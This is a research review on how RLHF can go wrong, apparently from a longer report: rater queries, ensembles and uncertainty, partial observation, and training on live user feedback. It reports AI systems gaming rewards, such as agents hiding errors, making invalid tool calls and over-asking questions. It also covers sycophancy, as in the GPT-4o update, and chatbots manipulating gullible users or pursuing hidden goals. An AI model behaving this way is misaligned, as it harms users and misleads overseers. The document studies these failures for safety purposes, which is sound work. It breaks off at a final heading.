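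A question can also be too easy to reveal what the person answering it values. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study what an observer can learn from watching someone decide. For example, a doctor who fears missing a heart attack might treat any patient whose probability of having one exceeds 20%, while a doctor who worries more about needless treatment might use a threshold of 40%. If tests always showed for certain whether a patient was having a heart attack, both doctors would make the same decisions, and an observer could never tell them apart. If a patient's probability was 30%, only the first doctor would treat, so a single case would distinguish them.

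Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs to reach precision ε is proportional to 1 / (p · ε), where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If such cases become ten times rarer, the observer needs ten times as many decisions. The theorem concerns decisions that people make anyway, not questions that a learner chooses, but it explains why a learner should not ask only about obvious cases.

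The two results are compatible. A patient at 30% is an easy case for each doctor, since one would certainly treat and the other certainly wouldn't. Only an observer who doesn't know the doctor's threshold is uncertain about the answer. But easy questions like this run out as the observer narrows down the threshold. To tell a threshold of 29% from one of 31%, the observer has to ask about a patient at 30%, and a doctor with either threshold would find that case difficult. Bıyık and colleagues found that their questions were particularly easy early in learning. Raters who answer exploratory queries would probably face harder comparisons as the reward model improves.

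In this account, a question is hard when the options are nearly equal in value to the person. Misleading answers are hard in another way, because the person confidently chooses the wrong one. In the question-answering task, raters were completely confident about more of the wrong arguments after RLHF than before. Under a rule based on information gain, those raters would count as ideal respondents.

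### Protecting raters' judgment

Developers could guard against this by sending difficult comparisons to better raters. In simulations, the dual active learning method became more accurate when it also chose whom to ask. Real raters are harder to sort. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer can't identify consistent raters with a questionnaire about these traits. Skill is also only a partial defence. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, the raters had relevant experience, yet RLHF raised the error rates of 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setting.

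Developers can instead repeat some questions and give less weight to raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this kind of check but leave open whether it produces better reward models. It would not catch a rater who is misled in the same way every time, because that rater's answers would be consistent.

More time per comparison might help, but it reduces the number of comparisons a developer can afford. If a share e of votes is wrong, the number of votes needed to identify the better answer with a given confidence is proportional to

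e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)².

Cutting the error rate from 40% to 30% reduces the number of votes needed by 78%, which would justify spending twice as long on each vote. A cut from 20% to 15% reduces it by 41%, which is too little to justify doubling the time. When more than half the votes are wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so only better judgments help. Slow review therefore makes most sense for the few comparisons on which raters do little better than chance.

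It is unclear whether more time helps raters judge misleading answers. In the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on programs from the model after RLHF than before it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more tests, but they still made more errors. On the questions about passages, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so the time limit may have caused some of the errors, but Wen and colleagues did not vary it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists extra time as an open question, along with discussion between raters and giving more weight to confident votes. Weighting votes by confidence looks risky if misleading answers make people surer of their mistakes.

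The evidence that a second AI system can help is better, although it comes from people making decisions and not from raters. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people discuss four decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with a chatbot. In half of the conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% of the time when a second, weaker model read the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation. The warnings also made people wary of honest advice, reducing the success of chatbots without a hidden goal by 8.6 percentage points.

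A developer who copied this design for raters would have to consider how common misleading answers are. If both kinds of error are equally bad, warnings that save 35 decisions in 100 manipulative conversations and spoil 8.6 in 100 honest ones are worthwhile only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. In the illustration with 1% misleading answers, even the worst query rule would stay below that level. Warnings would make more sense for particular tasks or answers where the risk is high. The spoiled decisions could also bias the reward model. In the hiring task, the second model too often mistook discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation, and raters who heeded such warnings would teach a policy to avoid balanced advice.

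The chatbots in that study were also following instructions to manipulate. A model that becomes misleading through training may be harder to catch. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had identified deliberately implanted deception almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

Replacing people with AI raters would not remove the problem. Wu asked AI models to compare answers, then told them that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched to that answer 91% of the time.

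Exploratory queries may also expose raters to more disturbing material if unusual answers are more often violent or cruel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that sustained distress could change what raters reward, for example by making them favour immediate comfort. If everyone on a project works under the same strain, their votes could shift in the same direction, and averaging would not cancel the shift. This is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from workers who moderate content or label unsafe material, and little comes from people who compare answers.

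Developers have reason to limit raters' exposure to disturbing answers for the raters' sake, regardless of how that exposure affects the labels. The method by Bıyık and colleagues offers a simple way to do so, because it can subtract a penalty from the information gain of each question. That penalty could rise with the number of disturbing answers a rater has already seen, and the system would stop asking once no question's information gain exceeded its penalty.

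## When is the reward model confident and wrong?

A pessimistic rule prevents reward hacking only if the reward model is uncertain about the answers it overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. Such a model can fit the raters' comparisons well and still be wrong about the answers a policy produces later. Whether the uncertainty estimate gives any warning depends on where the error comes from:

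| Source of error | Example | Do ensemble members disagree? | Effect of more ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Raters have judged few answers like this one | Usually | They correct the error |
| Bias shared by the models | Every member scores lists too highly | Hardly | They correct the error if raters see the affected answers |
| Wrong labels | Most raters believe a persuasive falsehood | Not once there are enough labels | They confirm the error |

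Uncertainty estimates can catch errors that come from too little data, but they tend to miss shared biases and wrong labels.

### What an ensemble's spread leaves out

The standard deviation across an ensemble measures how far its members are from one another, not how far they are from the truth. Statisticians split the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

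Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training run to another. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions from all possible runs. In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out bias and capture only part of the variance. For example, if all members of an ensemble train on the same data from different starting points, the spread of their predictions does not measure how the predictions would have changed with different data. Bias is part of epistemic uncertainty because more data can reduce it, but nobody can measure it without knowing the truth.

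They illustrate this with an ensemble of small neural networks that learns a curve from measurements. On the left, the curve oscillates rapidly and the measurements contain almost no noise. Regularization, which makes training favour simple functions, causes every network to fit a curve that is too smooth there. Since the networks agree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low even though the prediction is systematically wrong. The networks also estimate the noise, and their poor fit inflates that estimate. In RLHF, a pessimistic rule would barely discount answers with this kind of error, and an information-seeking rule would not query humans about them because it would attribute the error to differences in taste.

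*Can we trust our models?* (2026) agrees that the spread of a calibrated model cannot include bias, but argues that developers can still trust such a model locally. Calibrated here means, roughly, that the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors among cases with the same prediction. Developers can check this only on answers whose quality they know, and training moves the policy to other answers.

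In an early test on language reward models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) used artificial data with exactly known noise. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its error, though the correlation was stronger in larger ensembles. On real human comparisons, choosing queries by uncertainty brought no significant improvement. The Google DeepMind experiment later achieved much better results with 100 ensemble members and a simulated rater, so uncertainty can be a good guide for queries. Pessimism needs more than a good average correlation, because training pushes the policy toward the exceptions, where the reward model is confident and wrong.

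### Reward hacks that survived ensembles

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much of this problem an ensemble can solve. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each version, giving 25 for each task and model size.

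These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But after a policy had trained against one of them, they disagreed more about the policy's answers, especially if the models came from different pretraining runs. To that extent, the premise of pessimism holds, because optimisation increased disagreement.

Ensembles of five reward models also improved the results. In Best-of-N sampling on a summarising task, a single large reward model selected summaries that beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble whose members came from five separate pretraining runs reached 90%. Most of this benefit came from averaging the members' scores. Overall, the plain mean usually did as well or nearly as well as any other rule, though subtracting the standard deviation from it helped slightly with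 smaller models on this task.

Several reward hacks survived even in the ensembles with different pretraining:

| Task | Effect of training against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | About 50% of answers were lists, compared with 8% in the raters' data |
| Summaries judged on quality | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence of characters shared with the source |
| Summaries judged on factual accuracy | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

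Lists made up about 8% of both the answers raters chose and the answers they rejected, so the raters' preferences don't explain the lists. Raters did choose slightly longer summaries, and training amplified that preference until summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore distance from the data, such as the one in the language-model version of AE-Borda.

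More ratings could have corrected the score for lists, but a query rule based on disagreement would not have selected lists for rating. Raters would have seen plenty of them in ordinary samples from the trained policy. Passive exploration can therefore find an error that active selection misses. Greedy queries in ReQueST can do the same.

One source of shared bias is the language model a reward model starts from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. In earlier work, they had used reward models to score every item in the models' vocabularies as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained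 both on the same comparisons. Using 54 such prompts, the new study found that Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the word probabilities of the base language models. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on varying amounts of preference data. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama would probably share this bias, whereas adding members built on Gemma would expose it by making the ensemble disagree. Mixing base models is therefore worthwhile, but it can't reveal a bias that all of them have.

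### Why agreement proves little

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how an ensemble's error relates to its disagreement. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J],

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J,

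where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. For five judges with σ equal to 2, the square roots of these quantities are:

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

As the correlation between the judges' errors rises, their average becomes less accurate and they agree more. A penalty for disagreement is therefore smallest when the average is least accurate.

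No formula for combining the scores can detect an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an answer 8 points, its true quality may be 8 with no error, or 2 with a shared error of 6. Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result in both cases. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about quality, or further assumptions about the errors.

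Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the k judges:

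effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · average correlation of errors).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 amount to 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. People disagreed strongly about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. The same calculation gave about two effective votes on a task closer to reward modelling, in which the judges chose the better of two answers.

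A policy can learn to exploit what judges have in common. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on GSM8K using rewards from AI evaluators. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a reward based on the true answers.

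When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model's reasoning filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged rewards from the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed while the reward rose. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. This experiment did not penalize disagreement among the evaluators, so it does not test pessimism directly, but such a penalty can do little when nearly all of them reward the same bad reasoning.

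Ensembles remain useful against errors that their members do not share. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among up to 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. The ensemble overstated the quality of the selected answers less than single judges did, and it chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often. Penalising disagreement among the judges changed little. With the penalty, the ensemble chose a correct answer to 10.8% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for the plain average, a difference of one problem.

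### Four misled ratings

Wrong labels can make a pessimistic rule fail even if the reward model handles uncertainty perfectly. In the running example, A's estimated reward is 6 ± 0.5 and B's is 6.5 ± 2. Suppose B is misleading and its true reward is 2. An optimistic query rule selects B, and four raters score it directly on the reward scale. All four believe it and give it 8 points.

If the reward model assumes that ratings are correct apart from independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, it weights each piece of evidence by one over its variance. The earlier estimate has a weight of 1/2² = 0.25, and the four ratings have a combined weight of 4. The new values are

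estimate = (0.25 · 6.5 + 4 · 8) / 4.25 = 7.9,

standard deviation = 1 / √4.25 = 0.49.

Had the raters recognised the problem and given B 2 points each, the same calculation would have produced a low estimate:

| State of B | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound (k = 1) | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rating | 6.5 | 2 | 4.5 | A |
| After four misled ratings of 8 | 7.9 | 0.49 | 7.4 | B |
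| After four correct ratings of 2 | 2.3 | 0.49 | 1.8 | A |

A's lower bound stays at 5.5. After the misled ratings, the pessimistic rule deploys B, which it would have avoided if nobody had been asked to rate it. If A's estimate is accurate, B is four points worse than A. A single misled rating would have been enough to cause this, because it raises B's lower bound to 6.8.

The standard deviation is the same after correct and misled ratings because it depends on how many ratings there are, not on whether they are correct. After the misled ratings, B has both the higher estimate and the slightly lower standard deviation, so the rule chooses B for every value of the multiplier k, however large.

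A search for suspicious ratings could even make things worse, because the correct ratings look more like mistakes than the misled ones do. Given the earlier estimate, the misled average of 8 is only 0.7 standard deviations higher than expected, while the correct average of 2 is 2.2 standard deviations lower.

If two of the four raters are misled by B and two rate it correctly, B's lower bound is 4.6 and the rule keeps A. If three are misled, the bound is 6.0 and the rule deploys B. If each rater has a 30% chance of being misled, at least three of the four are misled 8% of the time. This rises to 56% if each rater's chance is 65%, about the share of wrong answers that raters approved in one of the tests by Wen and colleagues.

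### Raters who see only part of what happened

Careful raters can also give wrong labels if they cannot see everything a system did. For example, a coding agent may run many commands and show its user only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from ratings based on such partial information.

Let G be the true value of everything that happened, and G_obs the value a rater expects after seeing only the visible part. Lang and colleagues assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula but compare G_obs instead of G. They also assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns G_obs, up to a constant. The policy maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, when it should maximise J, the average of G.

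Two quantities describe how wrong the raters are about a policy:

E⁺ = average of max(0, G_obs − G), the overestimation,

E⁻ = average of max(0, G − G_obs), the underestimation.

The theorem compares the policy that looks best with the policy that is truly best. If they differ, so that neither is best by the other's standard, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of two faults:

- Deceptive inflation means that it looks better than the truly best policy and raters overestimate it more.
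- Overjustification means that raters underestimate it less, but it achieves this at a cost in true value.

The proof starts from the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for every policy because the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the overestimation minus the underestimation. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its gap is larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be larger, its E⁻ smaller, or both.

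In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 points, a failure is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −8 if the agent hides it, and not trying is worth 0. When the log has no record of an installation, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so such a log seems worth −2 on average.

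| The agent's approach | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4 |
| Do not install | 0 | −2 |

RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The term describes the effect on raters and doesn't require intent to deceive. Raters would have to suspect a hidden failure at least 62.5% of the time when they see a silent log to remove the incentive. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the learned policy switched between hiding and showing errors exactly at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

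Too much suspicion from the rater causes overjustification. Suppose a successful installation with a silent log is worth 10 points to the user, but a distrustful rater who sees the silent log expects only 5. The same installation with a long log that proves it succeeded is worth 8, because the user dislikes reading the log. The agent learns to produce the long log, and the user loses two points.

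Partial observation doesn't always cause failure, since the policy that looks best may also be the best one. But when it does, pessimism gives no protection. The theorem holds with unlimited comparisons, when no epistemic uncertainty remains and the lower bound therefore equals the estimate.

### Taking raters' beliefs into account

A rating can still be informative if the learner can account for what the rater believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. In the video, the hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and the evaluators approved. A learner that accounted for this false belief could count the approval in favour of grasping the ball, not placing the hand in front of it.

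Lang and colleagues built the raters' beliefs into the reward model in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy. The learner then found it in three of them. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings did not fully determine the reward.

Such gaps can remain no matter how many ratings the learner collects. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater considers the two possibilities equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of their values from the ratings. Values of 10 and 10 would produce the same ratings as values of 0 and 20, and a learner that settles on the second pair might conclude that suppressing errors is excellent.

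But modelling raters' beliefs does reveal the gap. Ordinary RLHF yields full confidence in the wrong reward, while a belief-aware learner can work out which rewards remain possible and treat the differences between them as uncertainty. A pessimistic rule can then discount for that uncertainty, though it might end up not installing anything. Lang and colleagues suggest this kind of conservative learning as future work. They also prove that small errors in modelling raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the reward, provided the correct beliefs would leave no gap.

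In practice, nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot has grasped the ball or a proof is correct. The learner needs a model flexible enough to represent the raters' true features and beliefs, not an exact copy of them. Lang and Forré propose adapting large AI models for this, but have not tested the idea.

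### Treating labels as less reliable

Some methods try to find wrong labels from the ratings alone. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Its model can make exceptions for individual labels, with a penalty that keeps these exceptions few. The method provably recovers the true reward if the share of wrong labels approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows. A trick that fools a fixed share of raters violates this condition.

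*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) allows a fixed share ε of the data to be wrong, even if an adversary chooses which. But even a small share can include every label on one kind of answer. If 1% of comparisons involve answers like B and all of those comparisons are mislabeled, ε is only 1%, but no correct label remains to show how good B is.

Disagreement among raters is another possible warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lowers the reward both where ensemble members disagree and where raters' judgments vary widely. The discount for rater disagreement would help if two raters gave B 8 points and two gave it 2, but not if all four gave it 8.

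A developer could instead assume that raters may share an error on unfamiliar answers. In the calculation for B, let that error have a standard deviation of s. The average of n ratings then has a variance of s² + 1/n, which never falls below s². After four ratings of 8, the results are:

| Assumed shared error, s | Estimate of B | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 0.49 | 7.4 |
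| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

With s equal to 3, the pessimistic rule keeps A, however many ratings of 8 B receives. It would therefore reject B forever even if B really were worth 8. The result also depends on a guess about s, since any value below about 2.5 still leads to B. Developers could base the guess on tasks where they know the right answer and can measure how often raters make the same mistake. Setting s high for unfamiliar answers and low for familiar ones would reduce the risk of rejecting good answers, but familiarity is a poor guide to deception because the same kind of misleading answer may keep fooling raters.

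### Independent checks

Evidence that does not share the raters' errors can help decide whether to deploy B. Suppose an independent test measures B's value with a noise of 1. With s equal to 3, a test result of 2 lowers B's lower bound to 2.4 and a result of 8 raises it to 6.9, so the rule deploys B after the second result but not the first. If the reward model assumes no shared error, it gives the test result the same weight as each of the four ratings. A result of 2 then leaves B's lower bound at 6.3, and the rule still deploys B. The test therefore works best when the reward model allows for errors that raters share.

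A few checks may be enough. When Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but gave the evaluator the true answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithmic reward may also have helped, because it heavily penalizes a trick that a check exposes. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99% adds 0.04 points to the reward, while a probability of 1% on a checked problem lowers it by about 4.5 points relative to 95%. Even if only 1% of problems have a check, the expected loss from a trick like this slightly exceeds the gain.

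A program can check answers to school-level mathematics by comparing them. For tasks whose results become clear only later, *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulation of what happens after the interaction before asking for their judgment. In the installation example, the rater would see the software fail to start. The paper's theoretical analysis finds that such hindsight generally reduces misalignment, but the rater still depends on the simulation being accurate. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings of the visible part with a few expensive ones from people who see everything.

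Checks are hardest to find for open-ended answers, where RLHF matters most. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge, because a single noisy check makes all the judges appear to share an error. They compared the rankings of two AI judges from different model families and found a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge ranked highly tended to rank low with the other.

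## What happens when the raters are also the users?

When people rate the answers they receive while using a product, every query is also a deployment, so the system can't follow both the query rule and the deployment rule when they select different answers. In the running example, the query rule would show the user answer B, which could be much worse than A, although the user came for help and never agreed to a test. The deployment rule would show A, and the system would learn nothing more about B. SEA's version for live users handles this conflict by testing mostly answers that already look good.

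Learning from users also exposes many more people to each experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on Love reactions, which are heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so the developer has to send about 1,000 replies to collect one reaction, whereas a paid rater votes on every comparison.

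A reaction also rates only one answer, so the effect of a user's good mood does not cancel out as it would in a comparison of two answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that models trained to predict users' reactions relied too much on how satisfied the user had been earlier in the conversation.

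### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. In 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how the company trains this agent on its users' behaviour. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor converts their responses into rewards.
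2. Training adjusts the model to earn more of these rewards.
3. The company runs the new version on a set of tests to check that it has not become worse.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

A cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens of users' interactions. Part of the reward depends on the agent's edits. To measure success, Cursor tracks whether those edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. In a test that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, edit persistence rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

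They do not describe selecting for uncertainty, so this is passive exploration. Fast cycles keep the data close to the current policy, which makes training more reliable, but they also mean users are always working with a version that is only hours old.

Composer found at least two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. A task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 points on average, which is worse than the 0 points from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

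The second hack was less obvious. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function. A pessimistic policy could fail in the same way if declining to act always receives a reward of zero with no penalty for uncertainty.

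### Which failures do users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it also makes the hacks easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work and object when the agent gets in the way, so each attempted hack produces something like a bug report.

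This is plausible for failures that obstruct people. A programmer notices when the agent breaks off a task or asks a fourth question. But monitoring revealed the second hack, and the rewards derived from users had encouraged both hacks. Jackson and colleagues also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but the two hacks show that Cursor's reward did not always capture this.

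The argument is weaker for failures that please people. Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot with different weights on predicted Love reactions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then gave each version to randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts per version:

| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
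|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often react with a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so the model learned to say goodbye. With the largest weight, it sometimes did so in reply after reply, while the user was still talking. This version still received the most hearts, and the researchers found the problem only by reading conversations. A 28% rise is only about 280 extra hearts per million replies, and most of it probably came from a more cheerful tone. Hearts provide almost no information about users who found the farewells annoying, because people who don't react leave no signal.

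Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to testing whether users notice harm. They used an AI classifier to examine over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of being persecuted or scripting every message to a partner. It was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's words in ways that went against their values.

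The last result is partly a product of the method, because the classifier often recognised such cases by the user's expressions of regret. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Still, we would expect this pattern if users penalise the harms they recognise and reward some of the harms they don't recognise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments that also fit this pattern. Participants rated a flattering AI as better and more trustworthy than a non-flattering one, and were more willing to use it again. Flattery also made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

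### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which led the model to admire a user who felt like a "prophet", shows how such preferences can affect a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, involving the model's memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. User feedback was therefore probably an important cause, but OpenAI did not isolate its effect from that of the other changes.

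User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts. It chose to trust the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The same kind of preference had shaped both the model's training and this test, so the test was not an independent check.

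The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained in public about the flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. This partly supports Cursor's argument, since real users helped expose the problem within days. But this took a release to everyone, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the new version had done well in the smaller test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the restored version, from late March, was also one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. That version had been in use for about a month.

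They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. This does not show that training on user feedback caused the crises. But some people for whom the chatbot had become an echo chamber used it for many hours every day, and a company that measures success by return visits would count them as satisfied.

### Targeting the few who are susceptible

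In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that the majority of users don't necessarily outvote a few who reward harmful answers, because a model can learn to treat the two groups differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds of conversation with users simulated by language models. The simulated users rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the policy learned from these ratings with a method that needs no comparisons between responses.

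In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. Another model wrote the users' backgrounds, which suggested that the gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

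A simple calculation shows why the size of the minority offers so little protection. Suppose ordinary users give good advice 1 point and harmful advice 0, while susceptible users do the reverse:

| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Harmful advice for susceptible users only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

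A policy that can't tell the groups apart follows the majority's preferences, but one that can gets the highest rating by targeting the minority. A test that averages over all users then shows a small improvement. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the policy usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves.

Standard tests did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data improved its test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In a booking task, where the policy had learned to hide errors by claiming that a booking had succeeded,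 this filter stopped the lies, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm. The study therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that a test with real people would be costly and possibly unethical. None of the later studies reviewed here repeats the training with real users, though the ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest that some real people approve of harmful answers.

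*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that newer models can adapt to a person's weaknesses. The researchers gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and fictional customer messages, in pairs that differed only in whether the customer mentioned a vulnerability. Twelve models used distress or money trouble to push the goal. Among the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more than saying money was no problem. The models were following an instruction, so the study does not show that feedback teaches this behaviour. But a model that already has the skill would need less training to use it to win approval.

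### What can a developer still keep apart?

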